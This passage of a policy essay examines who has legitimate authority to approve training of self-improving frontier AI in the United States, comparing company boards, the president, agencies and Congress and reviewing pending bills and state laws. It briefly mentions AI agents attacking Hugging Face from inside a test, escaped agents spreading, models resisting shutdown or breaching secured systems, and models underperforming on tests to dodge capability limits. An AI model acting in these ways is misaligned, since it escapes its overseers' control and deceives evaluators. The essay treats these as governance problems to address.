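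Good results would not solve this problem. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, criticize discussions of AI governance that look only at outcomes and neglect procedure. If a company board delayed every dangerous run and approved every safe one, the public would be fortunate, but it would have no way to make the next board do the same.

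Voters can replace a government, a legislature can limit what officials may do, and judges can enforce those limits. The public does not elect an AI developer's directors, who owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. Yet, as *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) observes, private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

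Lazar gives two reasons to doubt that a company can treat customers' acceptance of its terms of service as consent. A customer cannot consent for other people, and consent counts for little without a reasonable alternative. Both reasons apply to training successor models. Subscriptions help to pay for the next model, whose risks also fall on people who never subscribed. A customer who leaves one frontier developer will probably join another that is also using AI to build its successors.

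Companies also cannot gain democratic legitimacy by being more open. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes what Claude should value and how it should act. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) praises its transparency but argues that this is "not the same as democratic authorization." The essay proposes that the public help write such documents, and notes that Anthropic's own research has shown that democratic input works. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly concludes that corporate procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot supply authorization from a political community. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, also think that technology companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic.

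OpenAI accepts part of this argument. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says society must decide what those limits are. But the essay leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, proposing an international authority that could inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict deployment. It also called for strong public oversight.

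### The case for firms

The best argument for leaving the decision with companies is that they have much less power over people than a state does. A developer cannot tax, arrest or conscript anyone. Customers can change suppliers, employees can resign and investors can sell their shares, whereas few people can easily leave their country. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which concerns automated decisions in areas such as hiring and welfare, argues that private power also needs legitimation, but that the right method depends on the kind of power and the burden of the process, so it may differ from the method for state power. On this view, a company does not need to hold a public vote before it trains a model.

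Lazar distinguishes three forms of authorization. Governments act "in our name", using public resources, so citizens share responsibility for what they do. Companies sometimes act "on our behalf", for example when the law relies on them to remove pirated films from the internet. Usually they act only "by our leave", meaning the public tolerates what they do but they don't represent the public. Successor training currently falls into this last group. Lazar thinks a company acting by the public's leave must still be able to show that it has permission, but may not have to meet the same procedural standards as a government.

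Competition is the second protection, and OpenAI's November essay also relies on it. In June, OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* warned against concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. On 14 September, Altman warned more narrowly against concentrating it in a single person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also prefers competition to state ownership.

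The companies can also refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Officials saw this as a veto over an elected government, but Anthropic did not claim the right to set policy for the armed forces, which could buy from another company. A seller that declines a contract is deciding about its own work and needs no public mandate to do so.

These arguments support a company's right to refuse to train a successor more strongly than its right to train one. A developer that refuses gives up its own sales, while one that proceeds may expose everyone to risks they have not accepted. Competition between developers does not reduce those risks for bystanders, and may increase them by encouraging a race. The arguments therefore justify protecting a developer from being forced to train a successor, but they do not show that it should have the final decision on whether to proceed.

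### Applying the tests

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the legitimacy and accountability of AI governance as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table applies the same scale to four possible decision-makers in the United States on each of the five tests. The grades are judgements based on how each body has behaved or would have to behave under present law. "Agency" here means one that works under ordinary administrative law, except where noted.

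| | Company board | President alone | Agency under a statute | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Accountability | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Published reasons | Strained | Failing | Adequate, but failing under export-control law | Strong |
| Contestability | Failing | Strained | Adequate, but strained under export-control law | Strained |
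| Reversibility | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |

A company's board lacks democratic authorization because only shareholders, or in some companies a foundation or trust, choose its members. An elected president has only the powers that the Constitution and statutes give the office, which is why the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the steel mills. An agency gets its authority indirectly. Lazar wants a record that connects each decision with the people who authorized it, and an agency can provide one if Congress has clearly given it the power. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 may have broken that connection if the department skipped the process the statute requires.

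Congress has the best claim because its members represent the whole country and can debate a general rule before they vote on it. But about 340 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people live in the United States, so if everyone whom AI affects should have a say, all four bodies lack authorization from about 96% of them. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, write that any legitimate system must answer three questions: who should have a say, what the system should control, and how it should come about. An American law could answer the last two without giving foreigners a vote.

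The 2026 grading scheme takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A decision-maker must give information to an outside forum, and the forum must be able to question the decision-maker and impose consequences. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it depends on management for much of its information, and the shareholders who judge the board care mainly about returns. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the directors cannot realistically remove him.

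Congress can investigate a president, and voters can judge him. But voters judge him on his whole record, and the Constitution bars a second-term president from running again. Congress can also question an agency's leaders, cut its budget and change its powers. These checks work slowly and depend on cooperation, as Lutnick's apparent silence after the House members' questions about Fable 5 showed. Voters can remove members of Congress, though each member can blame the others for a bad law.

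Developers explain many of their decisions, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI, for example, has released perplexity figures for its models. InfoCom reports, citing TechCrunch, that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Citizens can therefore read OpenAI's account of its models but can't check whether it is right.

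*Who Can Say No* (2026) suggests that laboratories publish a map of who makes which decisions and a register of those decisions. This would inform the public about the laboratories' governance without giving competitors technical information. Any laboratory could do this now, and an authority could later require it of all of them.

Presidents acting alone do worst on this test. Nvidia's directors had said they did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, but Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed them to reinstate him, according to Lau and colleagues. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". The same objection applies to the approval of customers for GPT-5.6. Agencies must ordinarily explain their rules, but export-control law let Commerce restrict Fable 5 without publishing its evidence. Legislatures debate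 and vote in public, though members may support the same bill for different reasons.

**Contestability.** People outside a company have almost no way to challenge a decision to train a model before it causes harm. A developer can sue over a president's formal order, as Anthropic did, but has little to challenge when the request is informal. Agencies normally have to let the people they regulate respond, and courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions, but export-control law removes much of this protection. Laws are also hard to challenge, because judges can strike one down only if it violates the Constitution. The Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. Congress would therefore face less legal risk if it set general conditions for training than if it voted on particular companies.

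Decisions about self-improving AI differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company's board can quickly cancel its own plans, but the public can overrule the board only through a law. A new president can withdraw a predecessor's orders on the first day in office, and an agency can usually revoke a licence. Congress can repeal a law only by passing another, which the president may veto.

Successor training makes this test harder for all of them, because approvals are harder to undo than refusals. If officials refuse a run, the developer loses some months but can still start it later. If they approve a run and regret it, they can order the developer to delete the model, but they cannot as easily remove the code it wrote, the ideas it found or its influence on a later model. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger authorization for an approval than for a temporary refusal. Under that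 rule, a president could order a short pause alone, but only an agency with clear legal authority could let a run proceed.

### The president's mandate

In September 2026, Axios reported that Trump thought AI needed only one guardrail, a strong and smart president. The remark rests on competence, which Lazar rejects as a source of authority. A president also cannot guard against his own errors, and this safeguard would depend on voters choosing an able president every time, including for the terms after Trump's.

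A better argument for presidential control is that the president and vice president are the only officials the whole country elects. Trump won office lawfully, and his voters expected him to act. But his 2024 victory is weak evidence of what voters wanted on successor training, which hardly featured in the campaign. The most relevant promise in the Republican platform was to repeal President Biden's AI order, which Trump did. If voters gave him any mandate on the subject, it was for less federal control.

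Lau and colleagues think voters in the November midterms appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy in particular. But the exit poll they cite is weak evidence about who should approve training runs. It combines AI with data centres, which voters may oppose because of noise or electricity bills, and a voter worried about AI could favour a strict agency, a strong president or more competition.

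A poll that asked directly whom people trust to control AI would be more informative, but it would measure trust without conferring authority. People may trust scientists more than members of Congress and still not want scientists to make law. Such a poll would mainly help predict which decisions the public would accept.

The midterm result doesn't cancel the president's authority either. The Constitution gives the two branches separate elections so that neither alone can claim to speak for the people. Lazar's comparison with consent helps here, because consent covers only what someone agreed to and can be withdrawn. Voters gave the president the power to execute the laws and Congress the power to write them. A president who sets up a licensing system without a law is using a power that voters gave to Congress, even if most of them would like the result.

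In Harvard Magazine's *Leadership without good judgment undermines government legitimacy*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum defines legitimacy as "genuinely having the moral right to rule" and argues that this right depends partly on how a government exercises its power. On that view, a lawfully elected president could weaken his claim to legitimacy by approving self-improvement runs in secret or favouring companies that praised him.

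Supporters of presidential control can reply that the alternative may be control by an unelected company chief executive. The comparison is fair, and the president is more accountable in several ways. Courts can block his orders, Congress can summon his officials, the press has some legal right to government records, and his party can lose the next election. Most members of the public have no comparable power over Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Opponents of presidential approval therefore have to explain why approval by a company's founder would be better.

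But the president also has far more power than a chief executive, including command of the army and the prosecutors, so he should have to meet a higher standard. If he gained approval authority over the companies, they would lose some of the independence that now lets them refuse him. The comparison leaves out the agency and the legislature, which do better on authorization than the president or a company. It shows that a president has a better claim to the final decision than a company does, if those are the only two candidates.

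Congress has not yet made much use of its stronger claim to legitimacy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has not said whether he supports a joint committee. Such delays favor the executive, because in an emergency a president can act before Congress has agreed on which committee should hold hearings. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects much AI policy to be made in response to one urgent problem after another. Ball, who had criticized the White House's handling of Mythos, now works at OpenAI, though he writes that the essay's views are his own.

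*Who Can Say No* argues for a "polycentric" system rather than a single decision-maker. Several partly independent bodies would each have some influence and watch one another. These would include the laboratories; large investors, who could question the companies they own; and the hospitals, banks and courts that use frontier models, which would record the decisions those models affect. More observers would make it harder to hide a reckless run. However, investors and customers have no more authority than the laboratories to accept a risk on behalf of the public, so a polycentric system would still need a law specifying who could approve a run.

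## Laws that would give approval to a regulator, and limits on the president

By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed at least six laws that would determine who may stop a frontier model. None was close to passing, and some existed only as drafts or announcements. Most would assign the power to officials who work for the president, which would give the executive's control a legal basis. The sponsors are still negotiating the details that determine whether the laws would also limit that control.

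### The main proposals

According to Hashim and colleagues, three of the bills would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same short name for a different proposal.) Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before its release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The commerce secretary could block a release. The sponsors also promise civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency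 authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. His September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

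The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, but would not have to meet binding federal standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary would have an emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model if he found that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan revised the bill in November, without Obernolte's formal support.

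Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorization and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting one criterion is enough, some of today's models already qualify, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If a model must meet all of them, a company could train a powerful research system that stayed just outside the definition.

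Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, and would require an agency to license training and release. Employees who deployed an unauthorized system could face criminal penalties. Khanna had not introduced the bill by mid-November.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in Energy Department testing before release. Under the text posted on congress.wiki, the department would then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including "licensing requirements", based on what the tests had shown about "automated AI development capabilities" and other matters. Congress could therefore see evidence before deciding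 on licensing, but the department that might run the system would write the plan.

| Proposal | Who decides | What the power reaches | Grounds for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary, with CAISI | Internal use, release and the pace of development | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Release | No licence |
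| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Development, internal use and release, in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress at first, then a new agency | Advanced development and release | Abilities listed in the bill |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | A federal agency | Training and release | Capacity for recursive self-improvement |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy secretary | Release | Refusal to take part in testing |

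A bill's definitions can exclude successor training. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. A model still in the laboratory has no customers or revenue. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not have covered that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

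Starting dates also affect who gains power. Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, its standards would take effect in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. Until then, the secretary could halt models without the standards that are supposed to guide him. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over that period. The MONITOR Act's licences would have to wait until its regulator was set up. The two bans would last until an agency or a set of safeguards was ready, so an administration that liked the ban could prolong it by building the agency slowly.

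A company could usually appeal under the Administrative Procedure Act even if the bill did not mention appeals. A careful drafter would still say that the act applies, because export-control law largely excludes the act's application.

All these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte calls the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the new Senate, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*), and a president has little reason to sign a bill that limits his own power.

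### A limit on the pace of development

The SAFE draft is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of self-improvement. CAISI could make a company specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs it uses to build its models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

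A limit on growth needs a measure, a period and a ceiling. If CAISI used METR's time horizon as the measure, recent growth would be about 1.7 times per quarter. A ceiling of 1.35 times per quarter would restore the seven-month doubling of 2019 to 2025. Since nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists, CAISI would probably have to enforce the ceiling after training. A company whose horizon doubled in four months would have to wait three more months before using the new model to build a successor. That is close to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, but the wait would depend on the size of the jump.

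Developers now like to report high test scores, but a growth ceiling would give them a reason to want lower ones, which would let them proceed sooner. CAISI's own evaluators would therefore have to run the tests and check whether a model had performed below its ability.

Inputs are easier to verify because an inspector can count chips, computing time or agent-workdays before a run starts. But a laboratory that made its algorithms three times as efficient could use the same chips to do work that had previously needed three times as many. Input limits would have to cover experiments as well as the final run. Even then, they would slow the loop without stopping it, and CAISI would have to tighten them as algorithms improved.

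CAISI could write oversight levels in terms of Epoch's scale, for example by allowing AL4, where a person supervises, and forbidding AL5. "Meaningful" oversight would be hard to define, because a company could say that a human was in charge even if one engineer signed off a week's work by thousands of agents. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because it is "harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". A rule would have to specify what the supervisor can see, how long the review takes and whether the supervisor can stop the run.

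Even some opponents of slowing AI accept this kind of rule. Writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. He objects to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since researchers have long worked that way. The SAFE draft fits his view better than the two bans do, because CAISI could permit AI assistance while forbidding AI control. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer setting a threshold for severe risk and then giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer uses. They doubt that the benefits of pacing clearly outweigh its drawbacks, and they want to avoid any new regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse.

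The growth bound could be misused to favor one company, because nothing in the passages quoted above requires CAISI to give every company the same bound. Suppose one laboratory may double its capability every *d*₁ months and another every *d*₂ months. After *T* months the faster laboratory leads by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*₁ − *T*/*d*₂). With doubling times of four and seven months, it leads by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 5.9 after two. The misuse would be easy to miss because CAISI would have approved every run at both companies.

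### An ally and a critic

Suppose two laboratories each want to let an AI system carry out their next training run, with people watching but not approving individual steps. One laboratory's chief executive is a friend of the president, and the other's has criticized him on television. The laboratories have similar safety records. The president wants the friend's laboratory approved and the critic's refused.

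The SAFE draft would require each company to meet the level of oversight that CAISI demanded. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary for any reason. He could tell the secretary to have CAISI set a lenient level for the ally and a strict one for the critic. This would be awkward, because the embedded evaluators would have tested both companies' models and recorded similar results.

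The critic could take those results to court. Judges consider an agency's action arbitrary if it treats similar cases differently without good reason. The critic could also argue that officials were punishing its speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a regulator may not punish a gun-rights group for its views by pressuring insurers. The critic might not get a quick ruling, though. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the parallel case and ruled for the government.

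Few people could challenge the ally's approval in court. To sue in federal court, a person must show an actual or imminent injury, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". A possible accident with a model that does not exist yet would seldom qualify. The SAFE draft's liability rules would give the ally a reason to be careful, but victims could sue under them only after being harmed.

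Under the FRONTIER Act, neither laboratory would need permission to begin. To stop the critic, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend that finding in court while the ally did the same thing without interference. This would protect the critic well, but the ally could also proceed unless the president's own secretary chose to act.

Under the MONITOR Act, the licence covers release, so the president would have no decision to make about training. He could still deny the critic a licence once its model was finished. The critic would lose sales but could keep using the model to build the next one. Independent testers would report on both models, which would make an obviously biased decision harder to hide. However, the department could threaten to stop recognizing a tester whose reports it disliked.

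An official could also harm the critic by never answering. Courts can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed a decision, but a judge who doesn't understand the tests may be reluctant to say how long they should take. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a release gate is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to run it. Officials in an understaffed office could blame any delay on the shortage, even a deliberate one.

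Anthropic's own draft bill, which it shared with members of Congress in the autumn, would protect the critic most. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. This would prevent another Fable 5 letter, which would benefit Anthropic, since it has just dealt with one. But if the secretary did not want to go to court about the ally, no other federal agency could act.

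The bills all protect a company that is refused approval better than they protect the public from a reckless approval, because the company has lawyers and an obvious injury. Drafters could reduce the imbalance by requiring a second signature for approvals only, perhaps from an independent tester, and by giving state attorneys general the right to sue over an approval. The Supreme Court has sometimes been more willing to hear lawsuits from states than from private citizens, notably in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case on greenhouse gases.

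### Whether a regulator can be independent of the president

The traditional way to keep a regulator independent of the president is to limit his power to dismiss its members. The Constitution sets out how a president appoints senior officials but not how he may remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it upheld a law that let a president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress gave similar protection to members of other bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is an obvious model for licensing training runs.

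The Court has since narrowed that exception. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it struck down the removal protection of an agency's single director, and read *Humphrey's Executor* as covering multimember expert bodies that do not wield substantial executive power. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He also dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. The Court let Slaughter's dismissal take effect while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it heard that December. It could overrule *Humphrey's Executor* in that case.

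If presidents may dismiss such officials at will, an AI commission could be independent in name only. The president could tell its members to refuse approval to a critic and replace any who would not. Even if the Supreme Court let some commissions keep their protection from dismissal, one that licensed AI training would probably not qualify, because granting licences and ordering companies to stop work look like executive power on most definitions. The Federal Reserve is the most likely exception. In May 2025 the Court called it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the country's first national banks. Congress could give an AI regulator the Reserve's structure and funding, but the regulator would still lack that history.

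This problem matters more for the agency in the Sanders and Casar bill and the independent safety agency that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes than for the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Those three bills put their regulators in the Commerce Department, whose secretary a president already controls. A presidential order of February 2025 also tells officials, even at independent agencies, to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. Under that order, a commission could not adopt its own reading of "meaningful human oversight" if the White House disagreed.

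Congress could give the decision to people whom the president cannot dismiss, such as federal judges, who serve for life. Anthropic's draft relies on them. Judges are well suited to reviewing a refusal, where a company and an agency disagree, but less suited to reviewing an approval, because the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes and a company and a friendly agency would have nothing to dispute. Outside lawyers could partly solve this problem by arguing against the approval, as they sometimes argue against the government in the surveillance court.

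Private testers are another possibility. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes such testers, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But the Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give private bodies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme that a private company helps run, partly because the FCC keeps the final decision. Testers could therefore give evidence and perhaps hold up an approval, but an official would probably still make the final decision.

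Congress could also approve AI companies itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter system that would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to win congressional approval and renew it every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A president could not grant a charter alone but could presumably veto one. Ten years is far too long to govern individual training runs, and companies would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on lobbying.

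A more modest approach would leave the president able to dismiss the decision-maker but make doing so politically harder. The statute would name one Senate-confirmed official who must sign each approval. To get an ally's run approved, the president might have to dismiss that person publicly, as Nixon had to do before he found someone willing to carry out his order. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, however, he could then appoint an acting official without a Senate vote, usually for up to 210 days. A bill could bar acting officials from approving runs, but a vacancy would then stop all approvals, including those for safe runs.

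### Restrictions written into the statute

If the regulator cannot be fully independent, the rules that bind its decisions matter more. Published criteria matter most because outsiders need them to compare applicants. Officials had published none when they chose GPT-5.6's first customers. A statute could require the regulator to publish each threshold, including its growth bounds, and apply it to every company. It could also require the regulator to publish how long each application has waited.

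One objection to published rules is that they go out of date. Fist and colleagues say that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. An agency that needs a year to change a rule would usually be enforcing an outdated one. It could instead publish changes that took effect at once and invite comments afterwards, as the Chinese ministries did with their registration requirement. A company that the new criteria happened to exclude could then argue that officials had designed them to exclude it.

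Written reasons make court review much more effective. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges assess an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. A commerce secretary who denied a critic approval for an invented safety reason would face the same test. The government can reply that writing a defensible opinion takes weeks, while escaped agents can spread in hours. A statute could address this by letting the secretary order a halt first and explain it later, with the order lapsing if no explanation came within, say, ten days.

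Deadlines are harder to design because lawmakers must decide what happens when the regulator misses one. American merger law lets most large mergers go ahead after a waiting period, usually 30 days, unless the government asks a court to block them. Applied to successor training, that rule would let a president approve an ally's application by telling the regulator to do nothing. If a missed deadline meant refusal, he could block a critic's application in the same way. A third option would send overdue applications to a panel of judges or testers.

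The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days, the maximum under the June order, is enough time for testers and developers to agree on how serious a flaw is and how to repair it. More testers would help, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

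Congress already requires presidents to give notice in other areas, with mixed results. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Requiring notice of each approval would cause very little delay if the notice could follow the decision by a day or two. The requirement would work better if an approval had no legal effect until the notice reached both parties' leaders in Congress, because the ally would then have its own reason to make sure officials sent it.

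Expiry dates force Congress to reconsider a power it has granted. The Cato Institute notes that most major provisions of the June draft had one. Expiry after a few weeks is a good safeguard for a single emergency order, and it need not slow the first response. It is riskier for a whole statute, because if the law lapses, the criteria and the right to appeal lapse too, while the president keeps his older powers over exports and contracts. He could also veto a renewal that added new restrictions.

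The best model for a ban on political use of the approval power comes from tax law. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the tax service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An official who receives such a request must report it. A similar ban would forbid the White House from asking the regulator to approve or refuse a particular company's run, while leaving the president free to propose general rules. The ban would cause little delay, since the regulator's staff could act without waiting for the president.

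A law forbidding presidents to discuss individual cases with the regulator would be hard to enforce. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon his staff. A court that allowed presidents to dismiss regulators freely might also doubt that Congress can forbid a president to speak to them about a case. A duty to report such conversations might survive better than the criminal penalty, and it would at least produce a record. The ban would need an exception for temporary halts, because in an emergency a president needs to discuss a single company with the regulator. An exception for approvals would be much harder to justify.

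### State laws as a separate check

A president cannot dismiss a governor or a state attorney general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, where successor training takes place. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the act will affect AI governance nationwide. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

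The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended much of this. It barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. State attorneys general could still sue companies that broke the draft's rules, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that the federal government could freeze any such lawsuit by filing its own. A president could have protected an ally by having the Justice Department file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

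The November and December bills reversed this. None of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. The SAFE draft's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling". Anthropic's draft would still displace some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

If federal officials approved a reckless run by a company allied with the president, California, where most frontier developers are based, could enforce stricter rules against it. But no state could authorize a run that federal officials had refused, so state law would not help a company that had criticized the president. State law therefore makes up for only part of what the federal bills lack. Even that depends on the federal law stating clearly that an approval does not override stricter state rules. Otherwise, the president's ally would argue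 that a state ban conflicts with its federal licence.

Industry objects that 50 sets of state rules would be costly and confusing. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a Washington panel on 1 December that such costs hurt smaller businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is weaker here because the few companies that can train a frontier model can afford compliance lawyers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the same panel that three years without state laws would be "a lifetime in AI".

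State officials can also abuse their power. An ambitious attorney general might pursue a company because it was close to the president, and the company would then need the same protections against the state that a critic of the president needs against the federal government. State laws would slow approvals, but they would do little to slow a federal order to stop in a real emergency, since a company can obey both the order and a stricter state rule. According to Lau and colleagues, states may move faster than Congress in 2027. In November, Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in five states, including Georgia and Texas.
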